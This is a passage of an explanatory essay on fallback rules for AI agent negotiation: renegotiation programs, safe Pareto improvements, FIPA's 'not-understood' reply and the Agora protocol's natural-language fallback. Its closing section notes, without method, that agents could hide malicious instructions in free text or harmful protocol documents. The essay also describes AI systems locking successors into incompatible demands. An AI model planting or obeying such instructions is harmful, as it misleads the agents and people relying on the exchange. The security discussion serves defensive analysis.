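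Let *q* be the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 submitting this program, and suppose player 2's only alternative is "always slot 2". If player 1 submits "always slot 1", the expected payoff is 3*q*. Accepting slot 2 gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in either case, and no cleverer program does better than that. Player 1 should therefore insist on slot 1 if *q* is above one third. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, both submit unconditional demands, the meeting doesn't happen, and both get 0.

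Each player made the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium. It is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which each program is the best reply to the one the other player actually submits. The ability to read code did not prevent the miscoordination, because a program that always picks slot 1 ignores what it reads. Two of the flexible programs would also have clashed, since neither would find "always slot 1" or "always slot 2" in the other's code.

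### The renegotiation program line by line

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose letting both players keep their demands and adding a step for when the demands clash. A renegotiation program has two parts that its author can choose. One is a default program, such as "always slot 1". The other is a renegotiation function, which takes any outcome and returns one that leaves neither player worse off. For at least one outcome, it must return a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

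Suppose both players use a function that changes every mismatch to a meeting at slot 3 and leaves agreed meetings alone. Player 1's program then runs like this:

1. It checks whether player 2's program also follows the renegotiation template. If it doesn't, player 1's program runs its default against player 2's program and stops there.
2. If it does, player 1's program works out what the two defaults would do against each other. They would pick slots 1 and 2.
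3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to this outcome. Both return slot 3.
4. Because the results are the same, it picks slot 3.
5. If the results had differed, it would have picked slot 1, as its default does.

Player 2's program goes through the same steps and also picks slot 3. The meeting takes place and both get 1.

Players who worry that a willingness to renegotiate looks weak still have reason to submit a program that does so, because adding renegotiation to any default never makes them worse off and sometimes makes them better off. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the default applies. If both renegotiate but their functions return different outcomes, the defaults also apply. If the functions agree, the result is at least as good for both players as the default outcome.

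The first two cases assume that the other program won't punish renegotiation. That is, it treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default, unless the two renegotiate.

The flexible program that player 1 expected player 2 to use, if read literally, breaks this assumption because it gives in only to the exact text "always slot 1". If player 1 wraps that demand in a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so the flexible program picks slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of the 3 that the bare demand would have earned. The assumption holds only if the flexible program looks inside the wrapper and responds to the default it finds there. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that players would deliberately treat the wrapped and bare demands differently, but programs written before the template existed might do so by accident.

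The argument also assumes that players renegotiate when doing so makes no difference to their expected payoff. This matters for adoption because a player who is certain that nobody else uses the template has no reason, within the theory, to support it except this tie-breaking rule. If supporting the template lowered their payoff even slightly, they would do better not to support it.

### How far each player is willing to go

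In the example, both players happened to choose the same renegotiation function. If player 1's function had changed mismatches to slot 1 and player 2's had changed them to slot 2, the players would still have disagreed, so the programs would have gone back to their defaults and both players would have got 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. The programs compare their lists, and a shared selection rule picks an outcome that appears on both. If there is none, the defaults apply.

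Suppose player 1 lists slot 1 and every outcome that is worse than slot 1 for at least one player and better for neither. Player 2 does the same with slot 2. Neither player's list then contains an outcome that gives the other player more than 1, so the best outcome on both lists is slot 3, which gives each player 1. If player 2 had been willing to meet at slot 1, player 1 could still have got 3.

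The value of 1 has a general definition. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The **Pareto meet minimum** gives each player the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meetings at slot 1 and slot 2, plus lotteries between them. Player 1 gets 3 at slot 1, 1 at slot 2, and something in between from a lottery, so their lowest efficient payoff is 1. Player 2's is also 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the payoffs at slot 3, even though slot 3 is not efficient.

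The Pareto meet minimum gives each player what that player would get by giving in completely, which is why both should be willing to go at least that far. If player 1 offers to fall back to slot 3, player 2 gets no more than it could have had by accepting slot 1, so it has little reason to respond by bargaining harder.

The list has to depend on the other player's program. Suppose that, against some version of player 2, renegotiation would already lead to a lottery worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.75 to player 2. If player 1 now adds slot 3 to the list regardless of the opponent, the selection rule might pick slot 3, and player 1 would lose 0.5. To avoid this, player 1's program starts from the outcome it would otherwise reach. It then adds outcomes that:

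- pay player 1 at least as much as before, and at least 1;
- pay player 2 exactly what player 2 got before, or 1 if that is more.

If the default is the mismatch at (0, 0), player 1 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and player 2 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so (1, 1) is the only outcome they both add. If the default is the lottery at (1.5, 0.75), player 1 adds only outcomes that give player 1 at least 1.5 and player 2 exactly 1, which excludes slot 3.

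The main theorem is that players can always replace their programs with versions extended in this way. Each player expects to do at least as well as before, and if all of them switch, nobody ends up below the Pareto meet minimum. This result also needs a no-punishment assumption. Each player must be certain that when they add such outcomes to their list, the other player's program will not remove any outcomes from its own list and will add, at most, some of the same ones.

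### Why the guarantee stops there

If the two assistants could toss a shared coin to choose between slots 1 and 2, each player would get 2 on average, twice what the theorem guarantees. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that further rounds of renegotiation do not, in general, achieve this. For any fixed number of rounds, with each round starting from the result of the last and improving on it, there are subjective equilibria in which the players end up as close to the Pareto meet minimum as one likes.

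This can happen if each player expects the other to give up almost everything by the last round. Both then make only tiny concessions while they wait. In the Scheduling Game, they could finish at 1.01 each after a long series of improvements. The proof shows only that the assumptions don't rule this out, not that players will do it.

Adding the coin toss to the list could hurt player 1. If player 2 would also have accepted slot 1, the selection rule might now choose the coin toss instead, which would lower player 1's payoff by one point. Player 2 would also have a reason to take slot 1 off the list, since player 1 has shown a willingness to accept less. Offering slot 3 doesn't give player 2 that reason, because player 2's payoff from slot 3 is no higher than from slot 1.

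In a minimal core, the fallback therefore prevents the worst outcome but doesn't lead the agents to the best one. Moving from 1 to 2 would take something like a custom of tossing a coin when demands clash. The players could add this as an extension, without changing the core, by putting the coin toss on both lists. The selection rule would then never choose slot 3 over it.

### What the players must share beforehand

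In this case, the minimal core that the players must share consists of the template that lets each program recognise the other as willing to renegotiate, and the selection rule that picks one outcome when several are on both lists. The players can have different demands, defaults and ideas of fairness.

This core lets the programs compute a safe outcome from the payoffs, whereas the hospitals' fallback names an action, "Each buys for its own hospital", that only makes sense for purchasing. The same core could therefore apply to meetings, purchases or disputes over territory that nobody had in mind when writing it. But both programs must know all the payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume complete information and leave private information to later work.

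DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that the players have no reason to fight over the selection rule, even if it favours one of them, because they can offset any bias through their lists. If a rule would choose an outcome that they don't both want, they can each list only the outcome that they would have reached under another rule. They still have to use the same rule, just as they have to use the same programming language. A standards body could pick one without favouring anyone, much as it could pick which side of the road to drive on.

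Their appendix sketches a way for players to agree on a selection rule. Each player submits a program for every possible rule. One player names a rule, and the others then name theirs in turn. If they all name the same rule, the programs submitted for that rule run. Otherwise, the defaults apply. This resembles version negotiation and could be part of a revision procedure if agents supported an old and a new rule at the same time.

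The template is harder to revise, because programs that recognise no version of it in common would play their defaults against each other. In the Scheduling Game, both players would then get 0 even though both were willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues do not cover revisions, so their theory supplies a fallback but not a full procedure for changing it.

The theory also makes strong demands on the agents themselves:

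| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each program can read the other's source code exactly | A player could show one program and run another |
| A program can verify that another follows the template | An aggressive program could pass for a renegotiation program |
| All programs finish running | The programs could simulate each other forever |
| The players commit independently, without seeing each other's choice | The first to commit could try to force the other to give in |

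Deterministic programs also ensure that both sides compute the same default outcome. An agent that runs on a language model may answer differently each time. If each side ran the defaults separately, one might find a mismatch and the other an agreed meeting. To avoid this, they would have to share a single run or use the same random numbers. Developers may also be unwilling to publish the model and instructions that determine how their agent bargains. Oesterheld makes a similar point in AXRP about trading firms, which keep their algorithms secret, although he thinks a charity could well publish the code that decides its donations.

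DiGiovanni and colleagues call their setting idealised and suggest real arrangements that could approximate it. Smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically, could make one party's commitment depend on another's. Countries could write climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones. In both cases, a party would publish a limited set of rules without exposing everything about itself. An agent could perhaps do the same by publishing only a small negotiation module.

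### Improvements that do not depend on the default

The idea behind renegotiation goes back to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper's setting, players delegate a game to representatives whose skill they trust but whose choices they can't predict. The players can agree to tell their representatives to ignore some strategies and to value outcomes differently. Such an agreement is a **safe Pareto improvement** if it leaves every player at least as well off as the default would have, whatever the representatives would have done.

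For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could agree to a lottery in which each party's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This avoids the destruction of a war without requiring them to agree on a fair division.

Two players who both use the same renegotiation function also achieve a safe Pareto improvement, because the function never makes a default outcome worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues added an account of why each player would want to take part. Their players assign probabilities to what their representatives will do, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's players do not, and maximise their expected payoffs. A player who is confident of winning might therefore turn down an offer that looks attractive to an outsider.

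In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) instead have the players sign a binding agreement, then play a "token game" in which their moves have an effect only through that agreement. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original, the players should expect to play it the same way. This approach doesn't require programs to read each other.

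The example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede without an agreement, because swerving is always better. But the players can agree on it if player 1 promises to return part of the 8.

| Moves of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What the agreement makes them do |
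|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes and attitude to risk, so neither has a new reason to dare or swerve. No outcome is worse for either player than in the original game, and if both dare, each gets −2 instead of −9. A player who is sure of winning and one who fears a crash can therefore both accept the agreement, even though they disagree about what would have happened without it.

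Such improvements are not always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in tests on randomly generated games that payments between players made safe improvements much more frequent and larger than earlier methods did. A core could therefore do more for agents that can pay each other than for agents that can only choose actions. But it would have to include a payment system and a way to enforce the agreement, which would make it considerably less minimal.

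*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the fact. This would be a lighter requirement for agents from different developers than letting others read their source code in advance, since an agent could keep its workings private and still show later that it did what it promised.

### When a good fallback encourages higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement is safe relative to given defaults. If players know that a clash will lead to slot 3 rather than to no meeting, they may choose different defaults.

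The Scheduling Game shows how strong this effect can be. Without renegotiation, player 1 should insist on slot 1 only if the chance that player 2 gives in is above one third. Suppose that a clash now leads to a fallback worth *f* to each player. Insisting then pays 3*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*, while giving in still pays 1, so player 1 should insist if

*q* > (1 − *f*) / (3 − *f*).

The threshold is 33% at *f* = 0 and 20% at *f* = 0.5. It is zero at *f* = 1, the Pareto meet minimum, so insisting is worthwhile whenever there is any chance that the other player gives in. If both players reason this way, they always end up at slot 3 with a total of 2, whereas the total would be 4 if one of them gave in. The fallback prevents a failed meeting, but it could also replace some good meetings with mediocre ones.

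Players may refuse to take part in a safe improvement if it encourages others to demand more. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The agenda considers two conditions that could reassure players. The first requires a player's demands to be the same as if the other player had not taken part. The second requires them to be the same as if the player had known from the start that the other player would not take part.

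The difference matters when a player expects renegotiation and raises its demands in advance. Suppose an agent demands 60% of some resource from everyone, whether or not they renegotiate, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its counterpart wouldn't renegotiate. It meets the first condition but fails the second. Its higher demand could then cause conflict with an agent that doesn't support renegotiation. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear whether players need the stricter condition.

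The agenda also criticises the 2025 algorithm because its program with lists offers the Pareto meet minimum to anyone who uses the template, however aggressively they renegotiate. A counterpart can therefore push for more and lose little if the attempt fails. Making the offer only if the counterpart does not bargain harder appears to solve this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it formally. Agents might also base their demands on crude information, such as whether a counterpart renegotiates at all, and demand more of everyone who does. The no-punishment assumptions rule this out, but it is not known how often real agents would satisfy them.

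Timing also matters. Suppose two AI systems can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may commit before they learn that the demands are incompatible. If both had supported renegotiation first, they could have limited the damage. DiGiovanni worries that early systems or their developers could make commitments that rule out safe improvements later, including by accident. For instance, a blanket ban on an AI system changing its own goals could stop it from adopting a harmless new goal meant to draw threats away from what its owners care about. These risks are a reason to settle the core rules early, even if everything else stays open.

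There is little evidence on how language models handle this kind of renegotiation. DiGiovanni's agenda includes plans to test whether models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether they overlook such improvements when they would clearly help. The tests would start with conversations and later cover negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. For now, the agenda has only the informal observation that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though they can help with some conceptual tasks. If that is right, developers would do better to write the renegotiation steps in ordinary code than to rely on a language model to work them out during a negotiation.

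## The "not-understood" reply in the first agent communication standards

DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs can renegotiate only if each recognises the other's template. Agents from different developers may not even recognise each other's messages. In the 1990s two groups designed general languages for such agents. The second, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), made one type of message compulsory, a reply that means "I did not understand".

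Both languages draw on speech act theory. The philosopher John Austin noticed that some utterances are like physical actions because they change the state of the world. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) give the example, in their lecture slides, of Neville Chamberlain's 1939 broadcast that Britain was at war with Germany. Each message in an agent language therefore carries a label for the act the sender performs by sending it.

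KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US research programme around 1990. It supplies labels such as "ask-if", "tell" and "perform" for messages whose content is written in a separate language, such as the logical notation KIF. An agent that knows the labels can recognise a message as a question even if it can't read the content.

FIPA, a non-profit association of companies and universities, kept this division. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message, including "request", "inform", "propose" and "refuse". A companion document by FIPA (2002), the *ACL Message Structure Specification*, sets out the fields of a message. An order for gloves might use these:

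| Field | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Performative (the label) | request |
| Sender and receiver | the hospital's agent, the supplier's agent |
| Content | deliver 500 gloves on Tuesday |
| Language | the notation of the content |
| Ontology | medical-supplies, a vocabulary that defines "glove" |
| Reply-with | order-17, which the reply should quote |

Only the label is compulsory, though FIPA expected most messages to also have a sender, a receiver and content. Developers can add their own fields if the names start with "X-".

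### The one compulsory message type

An agent that complies with FIPA's standard must implement "not-understood". It can implement any or none of the other 21 message types, as long as it gives each one FIPA's meaning. A preliminary version by FIPA (2000) also made an exception for the messages an agent needs for its own management. Compliance was voluntary, even for FIPA's own members.

The rule works as a fallback only if an agent that can't process a message has to send the "not-understood" reply and the agent that receives the reply has to handle it. A duty to implement the message type seems to include both requirements. But in the companion document, FIPA wrote only that an agent "can" reply this way, so an agent that silently ignores unfamiliar messages might still pass as compliant.

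Supporting the reply takes little work. Jadex's *Class NotUnderstoodPlan*, part of a toolkit for building agents, sends it automatically when no other plan can handle a message. The same reply also works in every application. Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, counts this as an advantage over web protocols, which each had their own response codes. (Google's A2A has error replies with a similar purpose.)

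### A failed exchange

FIPA's own example of a failure is a question that uses an unknown vocabulary. With the glove order, it would go like this:

1. The hospital's agent sends its request and names "medical-supplies" as the ontology.
2. The supplier's agent sees that the message is a request, but it doesn't have this vocabulary and can't tell what to deliver. It does nothing.
3. It replies with "not-understood", a copy of the request, and the reason, "unknown ontology: medical-supplies".
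4. The hospital's agent concludes that no order exists. It can try another vocabulary or another supplier without risking a double delivery.

If the supplier's agent had not replied, the hospital's agent could not have determined whether the order was lost, ignored or already on its way. If it had then ordered again, the hospital might have received twice as many gloves as it needed.

The reply doesn't specify how the agents should continue. FIPA did not guarantee that the recipient would understand the reason, and expected only that a cooperative agent would try to explain the problem constructively. If the hospital's agent can't understand the reason, it can tell that the order failed but not how to rephrase it. It also shouldn't reply with its own "not-understood", because the two agents could then exchange them forever.

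In the model of tipping shares, this fallback has a value of about *f* = 0. An exchange that might have caused a loss fails harmlessly instead, but two agents that share nothing else still can't get the gloves delivered. A fallback that let them do some business would be more valuable, which is why later designers tried natural language.

The reply also works only when an agent notices that it hasn't understood, and it does not cover every failure that an agent does notice:

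| What goes wrong | Why "not-understood" doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The supplier's agent understands the order but won't fill it | It needs "refuse", which is optional |
| The supplier's agent tries to fill the order and fails | It needs "failure", which is optional |
| The hospital means 500 boxes and the supplier's agent reads 500 pairs | Neither agent notices a problem |
| Two hospitals both place their joint order | Every agent understands every message it receives |

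### Familiar labels with different meanings

KQML was more permissive than FIPA's language. It had a list of reserved labels, but an agent could support only one or two of them, and developers could add others if they agreed on the meaning. One of the reserved labels was "error", but agents didn't have to support it or any other reply.

Several dialects of KQML emerged. Many agents used variants of "tell" for nearly every message, so the label no longer showed whether the sender was asking, answering or ordering. A later proposal for a new KQML specification made few changes to the message fields but changed which labels were reserved and what they meant. In the late 1990s, agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, still couldn't communicate with each other.

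A familiar label with a different meaning is more dangerous than an unfamiliar one, because the receiver acts on the message when it could otherwise have rejected it. FIPA tried to prevent this by defining each label in formal logic and controlling changes centrally. Under FIPA's procedures (1998), a new specification went through drafts in April and July and reached version 1.0 in October. FIPA considered that version stable but not definitive, and field trials followed. FIPA (2000) required anyone proposing a new message type to supply a description, a formal definition and examples, and to show that the need was fairly general and that combining existing types would be cumbersome. A technical committee collected comments, and an official FIPA meeting had to approve the change.

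Even so, the label "cancel" changed meaning. In the 2000 version, it let an agent stop another agent from carrying out an earlier request. In the FIPA standard of 2002, it only informs the other agent that the sender no longer wants the action done. An agent that wants the action stopped has to send a separate request, which the other agent can ignore.

Suppose the hospital's agent follows the 2000 version and cancels its glove order. The supplier's agent follows the 2002 version, so it notes that the hospital no longer wants the gloves but ships them anyway. Both agents recognise "cancel", so neither sends "not-understood". They also can't detect the mismatch from the message, because none of FIPA's 13 standard message fields identifies which version of the library the sender follows.

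The logical formula for "cancel" is the same in both versions. FIPA corrected only the description in words, which hadn't matched the formula. A developer who worked from the formula would have been right both times, which is a point in favour of formal definitions.

### Why outsiders could not check the meanings

The main objection to FIPA's language concerns what those formulas describe. They define messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents. For example, agent *i* may inform agent *j* that *φ* is true only if

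*B*ᵢ*φ* ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*Bif*ⱼ*φ* ∨ *Uif*ⱼ*φ*).

The first part means that *i* believes *φ*. *Bif*ⱼ*φ* means that *j* believes either *φ* or its opposite, and *Uif*ⱼ*φ* means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So the sender must believe what it tells the receiver, and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that *j* believes *φ* (*B*ⱼ*φ*), but *j* doesn't have to believe it.

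According to Poslad, Michael Wooldridge argued in 2000 that nobody can verify such meanings. Suppose the supplier's agent informs the hospital's agent that 500 boxes of gloves are in stock, and they aren't. The supplier's agent followed the standard if it relied on an outdated stock list, but broke it if it knew the claim was false. The hospital sees the same message and the same missing gloves in both cases. Even the source code may not settle the question, because many programs contain nothing that clearly counts as a belief.

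Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani objected in 1999 that a fixed meaning suits only some situations. An agent that repeats the agreed delivery day at the end of a negotiation breaks the rule for "inform", because it believes the other agent already knows the day. A buyer also breaks the rule if it claims it can't pay more than $8 a box when its limit is $10, though people often haggle this way. Poslad also considers it unrealistic to assume that agents in electronic commerce are always sincere.

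The compulsory reply has the same weakness, because FIPA defined "not-understood" as a kind of "inform". FIPA conceded that no formula could fully capture what it means for one agent not to understand another. Its formula covers the reason for the failure, the fact that the original message was sent, and who sent it. The replying agent's promise that it has done nothing as a result, which lets the hospital safely order again, appears only in the accompanying description. The hospital can check this promise, unlike a belief, because it will see whether gloves from the first order arrive.

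### Meanings based on public commitments

Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that FIPA's definitions left out the society in which agents communicate. In the alternative that Poslad describes, agents have roles, such as buyer and seller, and each role comes with commitments to the others. For example, a seller that quotes a price could be committed to sell at that price for 24 hours, whatever it believed when it sent the quote. Anyone with a record of the messages and the sale could then check whether the seller kept its commitment, without developers having to reveal how their agents work.

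Roles also help with authority. A purchasing agent may sincerely want an order to go through even though it exceeds what the hospital has authorised the agent to spend. FIPA's definitions don't cover this, and its library has no message types for granting or withholding permission.

Andrew Jones and Xavier Parent thought that talk of commitments confused rules that regulate an activity people could do without them, such as traffic rules, with rules that create an activity, such as the rules of a game. In 2003 they proposed basing the meaning of messages on public conventions instead of intentions or commitments. On this view, a message is a promise because the community treats it as one.

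Chris Reed and colleagues suggested in 2002 that agents could agree on the exact meaning of a message type before using it. This would make meanings an extension rather than part of the core. Poslad points out that reaching agreement could take several rounds of messages and even a vote, which would add considerably to the computation.

Public meanings seem clearly better than private ones for agents from different developers, because each side has little reason to rely on a rule that nobody can check. But public meanings still require a shared vocabulary, and someone has to keep the records and act on breaches.

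FIPA discussed definitions based on obligations in the early 2000s but never turned them into a standard. It did standardise interaction protocols, which are fixed sequences of messages for exchanges such as requests, auctions and calls for bids. An outsider can see whether an agent follows such a sequence. The protocols were optional, but FIPA warned developers that using the language without one was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". In practice, FIPA therefore relied partly on public patterns of behaviour to give messages their meaning.

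### Why the standard faded

Toolkits such as Jadex supported FIPA's messages, and the research project CRUMPET used FIPA's compact message encoding to connect mobile devices to services over slow wireless links. But Poslad wrote in 2007 that most models of agent systems since the mid-1980s had produced systems in which one developer built all the agents. FIPA became part of the IEEE Computer Society in 2005, according to the reference notes *FIPA-ACL Specifications*. Developers of today's agents mostly use newer protocols such as MCP and A2A.

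Some of the causes were in the design. FIPA's 22 message types overlapped, while much of the web worked with two basic patterns, request-and-reply and notification. Different parts of the standard used unlinked notations, so software could not easily check that a whole message was consistent. Reasoning about beliefs and intentions could also take an impractical amount of computation.

FIPA also committed too early to a single method of transporting messages. Its first specifications required IIOP, which suited private wired networks with little traffic and no firewalls. IIOP worked less well when developers wanted to use agents across firewalls, over wireless links or for large numbers of transactions, so FIPA had to allow several methods. The first specifications also treated the transport service as an agent, so sending one message took at least two messages. Both problems arose because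 the core was too specific, and FIPA had to revise it to fix them.

Other causes lay in the market. Developers gain little from a common language if their agents communicate only with each other. Poslad estimated that ten to twenty major initiatives were working on standards for connecting distributed systems, and most of them built on the web's existing transport and data formats. The widespread networks and devices that would have made it useful for agents to communicate with unfamiliar agents were only just emerging in 2007.

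It is hard to say which set of causes mattered more. The web's simpler protocols won, but they started with far more users, so their success doesn't show that simplicity alone would have saved FIPA. Caxton, a more recent software project, gives a small hint of what developers valued. Its *0003. FIPA Messaging Protocol* adopts FIPA's language because designing a new one would take significant effort and make it harder to connect with existing agents. *0012. Pragmatic FIPA Subset* keeps labels such as "request" but replaces the formal content language with JSON, an ordinary data format, and drops the ontology field from its example. This makes messages easier to write, but the receiving agent no longer has a named vocabulary to report as unknown.

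## Agora and natural language as the fallback

FIPA's compulsory reply let two agents with no shared vocabulary find out that an order had failed, but they still couldn't get the gloves delivered. Agents that run on language models can instead write to each other in English. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, which uses this as its fallback. Agora's core consists of a message envelope, a way of naming protocol documents, and natural language for whatever the documents don't cover.

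Marro and colleagues wanted communication between agents to be versatile, cheap to run and easy for developers to support, but argued that no single format achieves all three. A fixed banking interface is easy to support but covers only banking. Natural language covers almost anything, but every message needs a language model, which costs far more to run than ordinary code and may misread the request. Agora therefore uses ordinary code for frequent exchanges and natural language for rare ones.

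### Envelope, documents and fallback

An Agora message has three fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| protocolHash | The identifier of a protocol document, or nothing if the message is in natural language |
| protocolSources | Addresses from which the receiver can download the document |
| body | The message itself |

A **protocol document** is a plain-text description of a way to communicate, with everything an agent needs to take part. Its identifier is a hash, a short string calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a different one. Agents can therefore name documents without a central register and check that they have downloaded the right text.

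The hash also solves a problem that FIPA had with "cancel", whose meaning changed between versions while the messages looked the same. In Agora, each structured message identifies the exact text it follows. If the document defines a quantity of gloves as a number of pairs, both agents have that definition.

When a message with a hash arrives, the receiver does the following:

1. If it already has code for that document, it runs the code.
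2. If it doesn't, it obtains the document, checks the hash, and has its language model read the document and work out a reply.
3. If such requests keep coming, its language model can write code to handle them from then on.
4. If it can't use the document at all, it replies "rejected".

The sender can then write the request in natural language and leave the hash empty. It can do the same if the code fails unexpectedly. Agents don't have to support any particular document, so each document is an extension. However, the design relies on every agent handling natural language, so agents without a language model can't use the fallback.

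Falling back to natural language is harmless for a question, but it can duplicate an order. Suppose the supplier's code crashes just after booking a delivery of gloves. The hospital's agent receives the status "failure" and repeats the order in English, and the hospital gets twice the gloves it needs. Unlike FIPA's "not-understood", Agora's "failure" doesn't guarantee that the replying agent has done nothing, so a document for orders would have to add that guarantee or require order numbers that let the supplier recognise a repeat.

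### Two agents and a weather forecast

Marro and colleagues first demonstrated Agora with two agents. One ran on Llama 3 405B and managed bookings for guided tours in London. The other ran on GPT-4o and provided weather forecasts. Their exchange went like this:

1. The tour agent asks in English for the London forecast for 27 September 2024.
2. The weather agent's language model queries a database and answers in English that it will rain, with 11 °C and 12 mm of precipitation.
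3. As such requests add up, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable document, and finds none.
4. The tour agent proposes a format with a date and a location in the request, and a temperature, an amount of precipitation and a weather condition in the reply. The weather agent adds the order of the date, the units, and four permitted conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy. The tour agent accepts and writes up the final document.
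5. Each agent's language model writes code for its own side.
6. From then on, the tour agent sends the hash with a location and a date, and the two pieces of code handle the exchange without a language model.

If the weather agent goes offline, the tour agent can use the same document with another weather service.

Negotiating the document and writing the code cost 0.043 dollars in model fees. An exchange in natural language cost 0.020 dollars on average. If an exchange between two pieces of code costs practically nothing, *n* exchanges save 0.020*n* dollars, so the document pays for itself when

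0.020*n* > 0.043, that is, when *n* > 2.15.

The agents therefore save money from the third exchange onwards. If only one of them wrote code and the other kept paying, say, 0.010 dollars per exchange for its language model, they would need at most five exchanges. Cheaper models would hardly change the break-even point, because they would reduce the cost of both negotiating and chatting.

Agora's fallback, natural language, can handle nearly any request but costs money each time, so agents that meet often still have a reason to agree on a document. For agents that meet only once or twice, natural language is the sensible choice.

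The finished weather document leaves several points open, even though it is short and looks unambiguous. It doesn't specify whether "temperature" means the day's maximum or average, or what the weather agent should reply when it has no forecast for a place. "Location" can be any text, so "London" could also mean the city in Ontario. In English, the weather agent could have mentioned a thunderstorm, but the document's closest option is "rainy".

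### A network of 100 agents

In a larger test, Marro and colleagues connected 85 assistants, which made requests, to 15 servers, which offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food delivery. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B or Gemini 1.5 Pro. They handled 1,000 randomly generated requests, from checking the weather to ordering one of every dish on a menu.

Fixed thresholds determined when the agents stopped using natural language. After three exchanges with the same server about the same type of task, an assistant looked for a suitable existing document. After five, it negotiated a new one. A server asked for a negotiation once it had handled ten natural-language requests, from any assistants, since the last negotiation. Agents could store their documents in three shared databases, which regularly exchanged them.

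The whole run cost 7.67 dollars, compared with 36.23 dollars for a network that used only natural language. That is about 0.8 cents per request instead of 3.6. The Agora network's costs break down as follows:

| Activity | Share of the cost | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language messages | 54% | $4.14 |
| Checking whether existing documents were suitable | 22% | $1.69 |
| Writing code | 17% | $1.30 |
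| Negotiating documents | 6% | $0.46 |

Each negotiation cost more than any other single activity, but the agents negotiated so rarely that they spent almost four times as much in total on looking for a suitable document. About one exchange in nine still used natural language, assuming such messages cost the same in both networks.

The saving depends on how often the same agents deal with each other. Marro and colleagues gave a few assistants far more requests than the rest, to imitate real traffic. If they had spread the 1,000 requests evenly, each assistant would have had about 12, or about four for each of three types of task. That would have been enough for an assistant to look for existing documents, but not to start a negotiation itself.

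Marro and colleagues also observed that the agents increasingly agreed on which documents to use and formed longer chains of cooperation. To deliver a meal, for example, a restaurant's agent requested a driver from a delivery service, whose agent checked the traffic with a third agent. No agent knew the whole chain. But the researchers had set up the links between the agents by hand, so the agents only worked out how to talk to partners already chosen for them.

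### What the network did not test

The assistants wanted answers, and the servers had no reason to withhold or distort them. In a real purchase, a supplier's agent might propose a document under which a missing delivery date means that any date is acceptable. The hospital's agent would then have to judge whether the document was fair as well as clear. Natural language doesn't solve the hospitals' original problem either. Two purchasing agents can discuss in English who should place a joint order, but nothing in Agora requires them to do so before ordering.

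Some agents that were partly cut off from each other independently negotiated similar documents for the same task. They could still communicate because the sender chose one of the available documents. Marro and colleagues don't report how often this happened, whether the agents settled on one document, or what the duplicates cost.

The Agora paper doesn't report how often the agents gave wrong answers either. Eight of the 1,000 requests failed because Google's service for Gemini didn't respond, and this happened about as often without Agora. But the figures would not include a well-formed answer with the wrong price or date, so it is unclear whether the cheaper network was as accurate.

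None of the agents was hostile. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) points out that Agora assumes a cooperative environment and has no explicit threat model. This is a serious gap for a protocol in which unfamiliar agents send each other text to read and turn into code. A hash proves only that nobody has altered a document, so a harmful document can still pass the check. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) also warns that free text between agents gives attackers more places to hide malicious instructions.

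The experiment used models from 2024, so its dollar amounts are mainly of historical interest. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) found that only two protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents develop message formats while they run. Most others specify a single format or let developers define several in advance.

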